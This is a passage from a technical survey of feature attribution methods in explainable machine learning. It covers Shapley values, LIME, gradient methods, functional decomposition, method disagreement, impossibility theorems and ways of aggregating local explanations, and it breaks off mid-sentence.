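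To choose among the eight methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear black box should recover its weights. For $f=2x_1+3x_2$ at the input (5, 1), vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, 2 and 3. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, 10 and 3, which reverses the ranking of the features. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three methods for continuous data, and LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion for binary features. They consider none of the eight suitable for other discrete features, such as a category with several values.

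The recommendation for continuous data assumes that the user wants the model's weights. Someone who asks how the model produced the output of 13 would prefer the attributions 10 and 3. Han and colleagues themselves show that a small change to the loss lets the scaling methods pass the test.

They used seven of the methods to explain a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They then altered the features each explanation ranked as least important, expecting little change in the prediction. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best. A benchmark that alters inputs in one way therefore favours methods built on the same kind of alteration.

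### Splitting the model into effects

Functional ANOVA, a technique from statistics whose name stands for analysis of variance, writes the model as a sum of effects:

$$f(x)=f_\varnothing+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots, \qquad f_S(x)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}f_T(x).$$

Each main effect $f_i$ belongs to one feature, and each interaction belongs to a group of features. The formula on the right defines a group's effect as the output when only that group is present, minus the effects of all smaller groups inside it. In the sickness score, with a healthy person as the baseline, the main effects are the 5 points for each symptom, and the interaction is the −8 for having both.

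The Shapley value adds a feature's main effect to an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{f_S(x)}{|S|}.$$

Fever and cough each get 5 − 8/2 = 1. Fumagalli and colleagues, who defined the baseline, marginal and conditional rules, call this a partial effect because it splits the interaction equally between the two symptoms. A pure effect excludes interactions, while a full effect includes the whole of each one. The choice of effect and the removal rule together determine the attribution. The table gives each symptom's attribution for a patient with both.

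| Comparison | Pure effect | Partial effect (Shapley) | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy person | +5 | +1 | −3 |
| An average patient, all four kinds equally common | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

These are six correct calculations for one patient and one model. They range from +5 to −3 because they compare the patient with different people and treat the interaction differently.

The framework also includes global methods, which apply the same three kinds of effect to the variance of the model's output or to its average error. The permutation test, for example, measures a full effect on the error. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't fully cover LIME, because LIME weights copies by their distance from the input. The framework also covers some gradient methods only in part.

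In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) proved that, for attributions, removing features and decomposing a function are two descriptions of the same methods. Every valid way of splitting a function into such a sum corresponds to a way of removing features. Under mild conditions, every removal-based attribution method is also a game-theoretic value for some game, even if its designers never thought about game theory.

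### Reporting interactions separately

When an attribution method divides an interaction's effect among the features involved, it hides the interaction. In one of Fumagalli and colleagues' experiments, a language model scored the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81, against a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" had a negative pure effect but a positive Shapley value. The difference came from its strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable", which make sense because "but" signals that the criticism isn't the reviewer's overall judgment.

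An interaction index gives such groups their own numbers. For two features $i$ and $j$, it starts from

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T),$$

the effect of adding both to a coalition $T$ minus the effects of adding each alone. With only two features, $T$ must be empty, and the sickness score gives −8.

With more features, the interaction between two of them depends on which others are present. In the three-symptom model, any two symptoms have an interaction of 0 when the third is absent and 12 when it is present. An index has to combine these numbers, and it may also have to make its terms add up to the output. If the explanation is limited to single symptoms and pairs, the Shapley–Taylor index gives 0 to each symptom and 4 to each pair. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values give −2 to each symptom and 6 to each pair. Both lists add up to 12, but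 the −2 is hard to interpret, since adding a symptom never lowers the output.

If an explanation includes only groups of features up to a certain size, the method still has to divide the effects of larger groups among the smaller ones. Including groups of every size avoids this, but there are usually far too many to read. Allowing only groups of one gives the ordinary Shapley value. Raising the size limit gives the reader more detail and leaves the method less to divide.

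### Why methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They objected when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

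Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. On a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, vanilla gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues' framework predicts this pattern, because the methods within each pair change the input in the same way.

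Disagreement was worse for a classifier of news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. This is partly because two lists are less likely to match in exact rank when there are more words to choose from. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, probably because both used the same few patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

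The decomposition framework lets us trace the disagreements between methods exactly. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) proved in *GRANITE* that if two methods remove features the same way, the difference between their attributions is a weighted sum of interactions. If two methods treat interactions the same way but one uses the marginal rule and the other the conditional rule, the difference comes entirely from the dependence between features. All of these methods would give the same attributions for a model without interactions applied to independent features.

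This result doesn't extend to all eight methods in Han and colleagues' class. The function $x^2$ has one feature, so it has no interactions and no dependence, but the methods still gave 6, 9 and 18. Two runs of the same method can also differ because of sampling error.

Herbinger and colleagues use their result to reduce disagreement. Their algorithm, GRANITE, splits the data into regions with as little interaction or dependence as possible. In the sickness example, one could split the patients by whether they have a cough. Fever then adds 5 points for people without a cough and subtracts 3 for people with one, and neither group has any interaction left to divide between the features. On a model of hourly bike rentals, one split reduced the gap between pure and full effects to 30% of its original size, and three levels of splits, which give at most eight regions, reduced it to 4%. The gap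 between the marginal and conditional rules fell to 36% with one level and 11% with three.

The method works best when effects change abruptly, since a smooth change may need many regions. Part of the agreement also comes from asking a narrower question. For example, attributions computed only among patients who have a cough no longer include the cough's own contribution.

The frameworks rarely contradict one another as descriptions, and all of them include Kernel SHAP, but they cover different sets of methods. Permutation tests fit the removal framework but not Han and colleagues' class, which does include vanilla gradients, a method that doesn't remove features. SHAP's class includes DeepLIFT, but Han and colleagues exclude it from theirs.

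Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, while Han and colleagues advise against Kernel SHAP for continuous data. Both groups describe Kernel SHAP correctly, but their advice conflicts because they have different aims. Covert and colleagues want to divide the model's output among the features, and Han and colleagues want to recover the model itself. No theorem about the methods can show which aim to choose. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

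### Attribution to training data and model components

Some recent frameworks cover more than feature attribution. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) also includes counterfactuals, rules and explanations generated by language models. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) covers only attribution, but it considers how a prediction depends on training examples and internal components, such as neurons and layers, as well as on the input. Separate research communities study these three kinds of attribution, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they use the same techniques.

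| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one at a time | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Vanilla gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear fit | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Datamodels follow the same steps as LIME. The researcher trains many models on different subsets of the training data and records each model's output for the input being explained. The researcher then fits a linear model that predicts this output from binary variables, one per training example, indicating whether the example was in the subset. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.

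Zhang and colleagues expect methods developed for one kind of attribution, whether to features, training data or model components, to carry over to the others. For example, researchers have already used Banzhaf values for training data, but the paper's table lists no equivalent for components. Zhang and colleagues also want to combine the three kinds, because feature attribution may show no reliance on a sensitive feature even when component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

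So far, the proposal rests on shared techniques, not on a theorem like those for feature attribution. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesize that attribution to data and components is also a form of function approximation. They acknowledge the opposing view that the three fields have different goals and have done well separately. They also acknowledge that some methods, such as those based on sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a few active features), don't fit the table.

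The three columns also differ in what removal means. Removing a training example naturally means training the model without it, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a replacement value, as they would for a missing income or a greyed-out image patch. But every coalition requires a new training run, and two runs on the same data can produce different models. Removing a neuron needs no retraining, but the researcher must again choose a replacement value, which could be zero, the neuron's average or its value on another input.

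## What a Shapley attribution does and does not reveal about a model

A Shapley value of zero does not always mean that the feature did not matter, and a positive value does not always mean that the model used the feature or that raising the feature would raise the output. These common readings can each be wrong even when the attributions are exact and the features are independent, so neither sampling error nor the choice between the marginal and conditional rules explains the mistakes.

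### A zero for the feature that fixes the output

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a model with two features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. The table gives the Shapley values for all four inputs when they are equally common, which makes the base value 0.75.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
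|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ alone determines the output, so changing $x_2$ would have no effect. But the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0, and that of $x_2$ is 0.25. If $x_1$ is added first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1. If it is added after $x_2$, the expected output falls from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. Adding $x_2$ raises the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.25.

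Real models rarely have two binary features and three possible outputs, so Létoffé and colleagues constructed a continuous model whose features range from 0 to 2. Setting $x_1 = 1$ still fixes the model's output at 1, but at (1, 1) the attributions are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) blames such results on the coalitions, arguing that the calculation includes some sets of features that it should leave out. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and all the coalitions but replace the value function:

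$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the output,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, $v$ is 1 for $x_1$ alone and for both features together, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under this rule, a feature gets 0 exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output.

These logic-based scores leave out much of what an ordinary attribution contains. For the patient with a sickness score of 2, only the two symptoms together guarantee that score, so fever and cough each get 0.5. The logic-based scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a symptom raised or lowered the result, and they have no units. For numerical outputs, the analyst has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. If a difference of up to 3 points counts as no change, every possible sickness score is treated as equal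 to 2, and both symptoms get zero.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from the SHAP software with rankings from their own tool on 11 datasets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the top-ranked features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, but 0 on images of handwritten digits and below 0.5 on most of the others. They concluded that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rely on SHAP.

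The main reply is that SHAP measures something different, namely how each feature contributes to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. At (1, 1) that gap is only 0.25. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the estimate of someone who knows nothing about the input and lowers the estimate of someone who already knows that $x_2 = 1$. These two effects average to zero, so $x_1$ gets zero. The same can happen with the sickness score. If the reference population's average score is 2 and the two symptoms are interchangeable in that population, fever and cough both get zero, although curing either one would raise the patient's score to 5.

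*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) supports this reply by separating several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature may have no effect on the model's function, no association with the outcome, no value for prediction or no causal effect, and one can hold without another. Suppose an outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Neither coin alone has any association with the outcome, but the two together determine it. Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers should benchmark two methods against each other only if both target the same meaning. By that standard, the low overlap on the 11 datasets shows that SHAP and the logic-based scores measure different things, not that either is wrong.

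This seems a good defence of the number, but not of how people commonly read it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the counterexamples prove Shapley values will mislead people about the relative importance of features for arbitrarily many classifiers. Whether they mislead someone depends on what that person takes "importance" to mean, and a doctor who sees a zero beside a symptom is unlikely to think of two effects cancelling out.

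*InstaSHAP* recommends checking whether a feature's attributions vary across inputs, because a feature that the model uses can still get zero at one input. In its example, the function $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, the attribution to $x_1$ is $\cos(2\pi x_1)$, which is zero at $x_1 = 0.25$. In the earlier two-feature model, the attribution to $x_1$ varies from 0.5 at (1, 0) to −0.5 at (0, 0). When features are independent, only a feature that the model never uses gets zero at every input.

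### Credit for a feature that played no part

A feature can have a non-zero attribution for a prediction even if the model didn't use it to make that prediction. Suppose a model has three inputs, $s$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs $x_1$ if $s = 0$ and $x_2$ if $s = 1$. For the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $s = 0$, it outputs the value of $x_1$, which is 1. The average output is 0.5, so the three attributions sum to $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

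| Order of joining | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $s$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $x_1$, $s$, $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $x_2$, $x_1$, $s$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $x_2$, $s$, $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| $s$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $s$, $x_2$, $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

$x_2$ gets credit in the three orders where it joins before the switch, because the output might come from $x_2$ until the switch is known. The switch gets zero, although it determined which input the model used. That zero is easier to defend than the credit for $x_2$, since the output would still be 1 if the switch were flipped. If $x_2$ were 0, the model would still take its output from $x_1$, but $x_2$ would get −1/8 and the switch 1/4.

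The logic-based scores don't solve this problem, since they still give $x_2$ credit. Fixing $x_1$ and the switch $s$ guarantees the output, but so does fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$, because the switch then makes no difference. The scores are 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/6 each for $x_2$ and $s$.

Amoukou and Brunel proved a general version of this result in 2026. Their theorem covers models that divide the inputs into rectangular regions and apply a separate linear formula in each. When the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is a sum with one term for every region, and the terms for regions that don't contain the input need not be zero. The switching model on which they also tested LIME is an example: it uses $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or negative and $a_3x_3 + a_4x_4$ when it is positive. For an input with a negative $x_6$, the attribution to the unused feature $x_3$ works out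 to

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(X_6 > 0)\;a_3\,\big(x_3 - \mathbb{E}[X_3]\big).$$

The factor of one half appears because $x_3$ joins before $x_6$ in half the orders. For the three coins, the same formula gives ½ × ½ × (1 − ½) = 1/8, as in the table.

Amoukou and Brunel write that Shapley values can credit a feature that is irrelevant both locally and globally. They use "globally irrelevant" to mean only that the feature doesn't help to mark the boundaries between regions. A feature that marks no boundary and has zero weight in every region still gets zero credit, as the dummy axiom requires. Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, but their regions are generally not rectangles, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

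They also tested how often attributions pick out the features in use, leaving the switching feature out of the scoring. In the simplest model, which uses two features in each case, Shapley values ranked 41% of the features in use in the top two, and LIME ranked 53% there. A single global ranking for all cases scored 50%. The result for Shapley values is much worse than the theorem implies. Its formula gives each feature in use three quarters of that feature's value in this model, and each unused feature a quarter, which should put about 80% of the features in use in the top two. Estimation error or some detail of the scoring may explain the gap.

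As with the zeros, one can defend the credit for $x_2$ because SHAP compares the prediction with an average that includes cases where $s = 1$, and $x_2$ matters in those cases. If every reference case had $s = 0$, $x_1$ would get the whole 0.5 and $x_2$ nothing. Amoukou and Brunel instead propose measuring importance separately within regions where the model behaves similarly.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues keep Shapley values but draw the reference cases mainly from inputs near the one being explained. Like other changes to the reference cases, this can reverse the sign of an attribution, because an output of 40 may be above the overall average but below the average for similar inputs. The analyst has to decide which inputs count as similar, and the attributions shrink towards zero as the neighbourhood gets smaller.

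### Predicting the effect of a change

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. The attribution to age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old. If changing the age also changes the attributions to other features, the doctor cannot conclude from these values that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. In one of the paper's examples, the attributions to age rise with age among similar patients, but the predicted risk for one of those patients falls when only the age increases.

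The two-feature model with outputs −0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 shows how this can happen. When $x_2 = 1$, changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5, yet $x_1$ gets an attribution of zero at both values. The whole change appears in the attribution to $x_2$, which rises from 0.25 to 0.75, although $x_2$ stays the same.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the attributions for one input can't support such predictions in general. Their theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means local accuracy, with the average prediction over the reference cases as the base value. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

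Suppose a user has to decide from the attributions alone whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Let $p$ be the user's chance of being right for the least favourable model in which the output rises, and $q$ the chance for the least favourable model in which it falls. The theorem implies that

$$p + q \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) and always answering "rises" (1 + 0) both give a total of 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

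The proof relies on changing the model far from the input. For example, suppose two models use only one feature, which ranges from 0 to 10, and the input's value is 5. Near 5, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls, but both output 50 at 5. Adjusting the outputs far from 5 can make both models average 40. Completeness and linearity then require the same attribution of 10 for both models. The same method can also produce two models that behave identically near 5 but have different attributions.

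The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the reference cases lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The theorem rules out two common uses of attributions when nothing more is known about the model. One is recourse, or advising someone how to change a feature to get a better prediction. The other is checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also point to research on eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that a criterion had no effect on the trial's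 hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

The guarantee fails because of the least favourable models, and the models people train in practice may be better behaved. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues considered the simple functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of reference distributions, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

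Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these changes little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds noise to the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

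The recourse test was less fair to SHAP than it looks, because it treated a larger attribution as stronger evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. SHAP would fail that test even on a linear model, where its attributions are $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. If extra income raises a score, a person with a below-average income still gets a negative attribution for it. This is probably also why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No value is below the minimum, so in a linear model the attribution has the same sign as the weight. Dividing each attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its average would have been a better test of SHAP. The theorem is unaffected, since it covers every way of using the attributions.

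Choosing reference cases close to the input would not be enough to solve the problem. If they all lie within the range of interest, the theorem's first assumption fails, so the theorem no longer applies. But if the model is a straight line and the reference cases are centred on the input, the attribution is zero whatever the slope, because the model's output for the input equals its average output over the reference cases.

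### What makes the prediction possible

A user who knows that the model is linear, and knows a feature's value and average, can recover the feature's weight from its attribution unless the value equals the average. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a differentiable model, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. How small depends on the model, so this doesn't help someone who wants to know the effect of a large change, such as a big pay rise.

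Attributions can be used to predict the effect of larger changes if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of one function per feature. The attribution to age then depends only on age, and the difference between the attributions at 43 and 53 is exactly how much the output changes when age changes from 43 to 53. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the user has attributions at two ages. A single attribution from an additive model still doesn't reveal the direction of change, and the one-feature models in the proof are additive.

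Few complex models are additive everywhere, but some are nearly additive among similar cases. Günther and colleagues measure this by how much a feature's attribution varies among cases that share the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most $\varepsilon$ on average for each of $d$ features, an additive model can match the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and a variance of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1. That is too large to be reassuring for a predicted probability, so the variance would have to be even smaller.

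One proposal is to give the doctor an explanation card that plots the attributions to age for the 50 most similar patients. The card also shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies only each patient's age. The doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age only if these two values are close together.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* sets a less demanding test. An explanation passes if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs, beyond what the user could tell from the original prediction. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth but passes for shallow trees. Passing means only that the attributions rule out some possible behaviour, which may not be the behaviour the user is asking about. The user also needs to know that the tree is shallow, which the attributions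 don't reveal. Users also can't rely on a reassuring explanation alone, because developers can build a model that looks harmless under perturbation-based explanations.

Often the simplest way to find out what a change would do is to make it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, $n$ random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least

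$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^{n} = 1 - 0.6^{\,n},$$

which is 92% after five runs. There are no false alarms, because any change in the output proves that the model is sensitive to the feature. The cost rises steeply when several features may matter only in combination. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

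## Other ways to summarise a model from many explanations

Submodular pick shows a reader a few explained predictions in full. Other methods average the explanations, sort them into groups or keep the few that best predict the model's other outputs, and each loses different information.

### Averaging SHAP values

The SHAP software's default ranking gives feature $j$ the score

$$\bar\phi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|,$$

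where $\phi_{ij}$ is the feature's attribution for input $i$. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who worked with explanation tools, and all ten used rankings of this kind.

Without the absolute values, positive and negative attributions would cancel out. In a linear model under the marginal rule, for instance, each feature's attributions average exactly zero over the reference cases. But taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so two very different models can get the same ranking.

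Suppose two banks score the risk of loan applicants, who have a high or low income and are either employees or self-employed. All four combinations are equally common. The table gives each score relative to the bank's average, and the part attributed to income.

| Applicant | Bank A: score | Bank A: income | Bank B: score | Bank B: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, high income | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
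| Employee, low income | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Self-employed, high income | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Self-employed, low income | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Mean absolute value | | 1 | | 1 |

At Bank A, a high income lowers everyone's risk. At Bank B, it lowers the risk of employees and raises that of the self-employed. Employment status accounts for the rest of each score. Both features have a mean absolute value of 1 at both banks, so a bar chart of these averages would look the same for each bank.

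SHAP's summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, keeps more information. It draws one dot per applicant for each feature, positioned by attribution and coloured by the feature's value. All of Bank A's high-income dots would lie at −1, while Bank B's would be split between −1 and +1. The plot would show that income affects Bank B's applicants differently, but not that the effect depends on employment status. Scatter plots of single features can help, but Okeson and colleagues consider it too burdensome to compare them for hundreds or thousands of features.

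An average also mixes how often a feature matters with how much it matters. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. Capital gain had the third-largest mean absolute attribution, 0.73, but was among the three largest attributions for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a smaller mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%.

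They suggest comparing several statistics. The range is the difference between a feature's largest and smallest attributions. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range, because a few people had extremely high losses. The difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles is less sensitive to outliers. In a model of mortality risk, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count ranked highly by the percentile difference, so the white count probably matters for more people. None of these statistics would distinguish the two banks, since income's attributions are −1 and +1 equally often at both.

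### Frequent words and rare words

In text, the way of combining the scores matters even more. van der Linden and colleagues tested three rules: the importance score in submodular pick, the average weight where a word appears, and a version of the importance score that favours words tied to one class. The class-based version is

$$I^H_j=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I_j,\qquad H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj},$$

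where $I_j$ is the original importance and $p_{cj}$ is the share of word $j$'s class-by-class importance that belongs to class $c$. The entropy $H_j$ is zero for a word tied to one class and grows as its importance spreads over more classes. With 20 classes, and with $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ at their extremes, the factor in brackets is 1 for a word tied to one class, 0.77 for a word split evenly between two and 0 for a word spread evenly over all 20.

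The experiment removed words from each document in order of global importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of short reviews and to sort posts into the 20 newsgroups. Removing words by submodular pick's importance score lowered the probability only slightly more than removing them at random, and the first few removals lowered it no more than random ones. The average did best on the reviews, and the class-based rule did best on the newsgroups.

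This is a serious weakness in the score that submodular pick maximises. The selected predictions may still be useful, because an explanation picked for a common word also shows the other words that drove that prediction.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, trace part of the problem to noise. They worked with Anchor, a method that marks a word if the model usually keeps its prediction when that word stays and the rest of the text changes. Some marks are wrong, and a common word gets many wrong marks because it occurs so often. In the made-up example below, Anchor wrongly marks about 1% of all occurrences.

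| Word | Occurrences | Marked | Square root of marks | Share marked | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| "refund" | 50 | 40 | 6.3 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| a word seen once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The square root, which is what submodular pick's importance becomes when every weight is 0 or 1, puts "the" first. The share of marked occurrences puts the word seen once first. To avoid both errors, Mor and colleagues estimate how many marks a word would get by chance and subtract them:

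$$q(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')} .$$

$A^+(w)$ and $A^-(w)$ count the word's marked and unmarked occurrences, and $\alpha$ is the assumed share of marks that are correct. The last column of the table uses $\alpha=0.5$, with 2,000 marked and 100,000 unmarked occurrences in the whole collection. "The" has 5% of the marks but also 9.9% of the unmarked occurrences, so chance explains nearly all of its marks. The user has to choose $\alpha$, and too high a value leaves in some of the noise.

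Explaining every word of every document is also slow. Running the released version of Anchor on 10,000 documents took Mor and colleagues almost two days, and it still took more than an hour after they optimised the code. They then kept a running list of the top words and skipped words that could no longer enter it. This and other shortcuts made the calculation up to 30 times faster, with a very small loss of quality.

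NormLIME should also favour rare words, because it averages a feature's scores over only the explanations that use it. The main evidence for NormLIME comes from images of digits, where this tendency matters less. Ahern and colleagues asked 83 people with graduate degrees which of four maps best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a digit from the other nine. NormLIME received 939 of the 1,660 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient methods 283 between them.

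The vote is weak evidence about submodular pick, because the LIME map combined the weights with a different formula. People also judged the maps by their own idea of a 3 or a 9, so a map could win the vote without showing what the network used.

### Grouping similar explanations

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, argue that one list of important features cannot describe a model that treats different groups differently. Their method, GAM (Global Attribution Mapping), sorts local explanations into groups and reports one real explanation from each, along with the size of the group:

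1. Take the absolute value of every attribution and divide by the explanation's total, so that each explanation becomes a list of shares.
2. Compute a distance between every pair of explanations.
3. Pick $K$ explanations at random as the first medoids, or centres.
4. Assign every explanation to its nearest medoid.
5. In each group, make the member with the smallest total distance to the others the new medoid. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the groups stop changing.

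The distance depends on how the two explanations rank the features. For lists of shares $\sigma$ and $\pi$, one version is

$$d(\sigma,\pi)=\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\,\mathbb{1}[\sigma \text{ and } \pi \text{ rank } i \text{ and } j \text{ in opposite orders}],\qquad w_i=\sigma_i\pi_i .$$

Disagreements near the top of the lists increase the distance most. Swapping the two leading features of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), at a distance of 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.032. Swapping the last two features of the first list gives a distance of 0.0009.

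GAM worked well on a dataset in which feature A determined the class for one group and feature B for the other. A neural network learned the task with 99% accuracy, and LIME explained 2,000 of its predictions. GAM split these explanations into a group of 953, where A had a share of 0.93 in the medoid, and a group of 1,047, where A's share was 0.05. Averaging the two medoids by group size would give A 0.47 and B 0.53, which doesn't describe any case in the data. When A determined the class in 75% of cases, GAM put 72% of the explanations in the group that relied on A. Submodular pick would probably show an example from each group, but not the group sizes.

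The distance formula can treat very different sparse explanations as identical. If one explanation gives all its weight to A and another gives all its weight to B, both products $w_i$ are zero, and so is the distance. The same would happen with two LIME explanations that have no words in common. The alternative distance that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend for large datasets also multiplies the shares, so it has the same problem. GAM is safer for tables where every feature gets some weight.

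GAM also discards signs. At Bank B, income and employment status each have a share of 0.5 for every applicant, so GAM would put all applicants in one group. Lundberg and colleagues suggested clustering SHAP values, which keeps the signs, but this would group high-income employees with low-income self-employed people, because both have attributions of −1 for income and −1 for employment status. The clusters would separate low-risk from high-risk applicants without showing that the model uses income in opposite ways for employees and self-employed people.

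There are many reasonable ways to divide a set of explanations. GAM's users can choose the number of groups, $K$, using a score that compares similarity within and between groups. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) leaves more of the decision to the analyst, who explores the groups and outliers in a visual tool.

### Keeping the explanations that predict best

A local surrogate is a small model, so one can test whether it also works for inputs other than its own. *ExplainReduce* makes this the basis for selection. It starts with $m$ local models $g_1,\dots,g_m$ and fills in a loss matrix,

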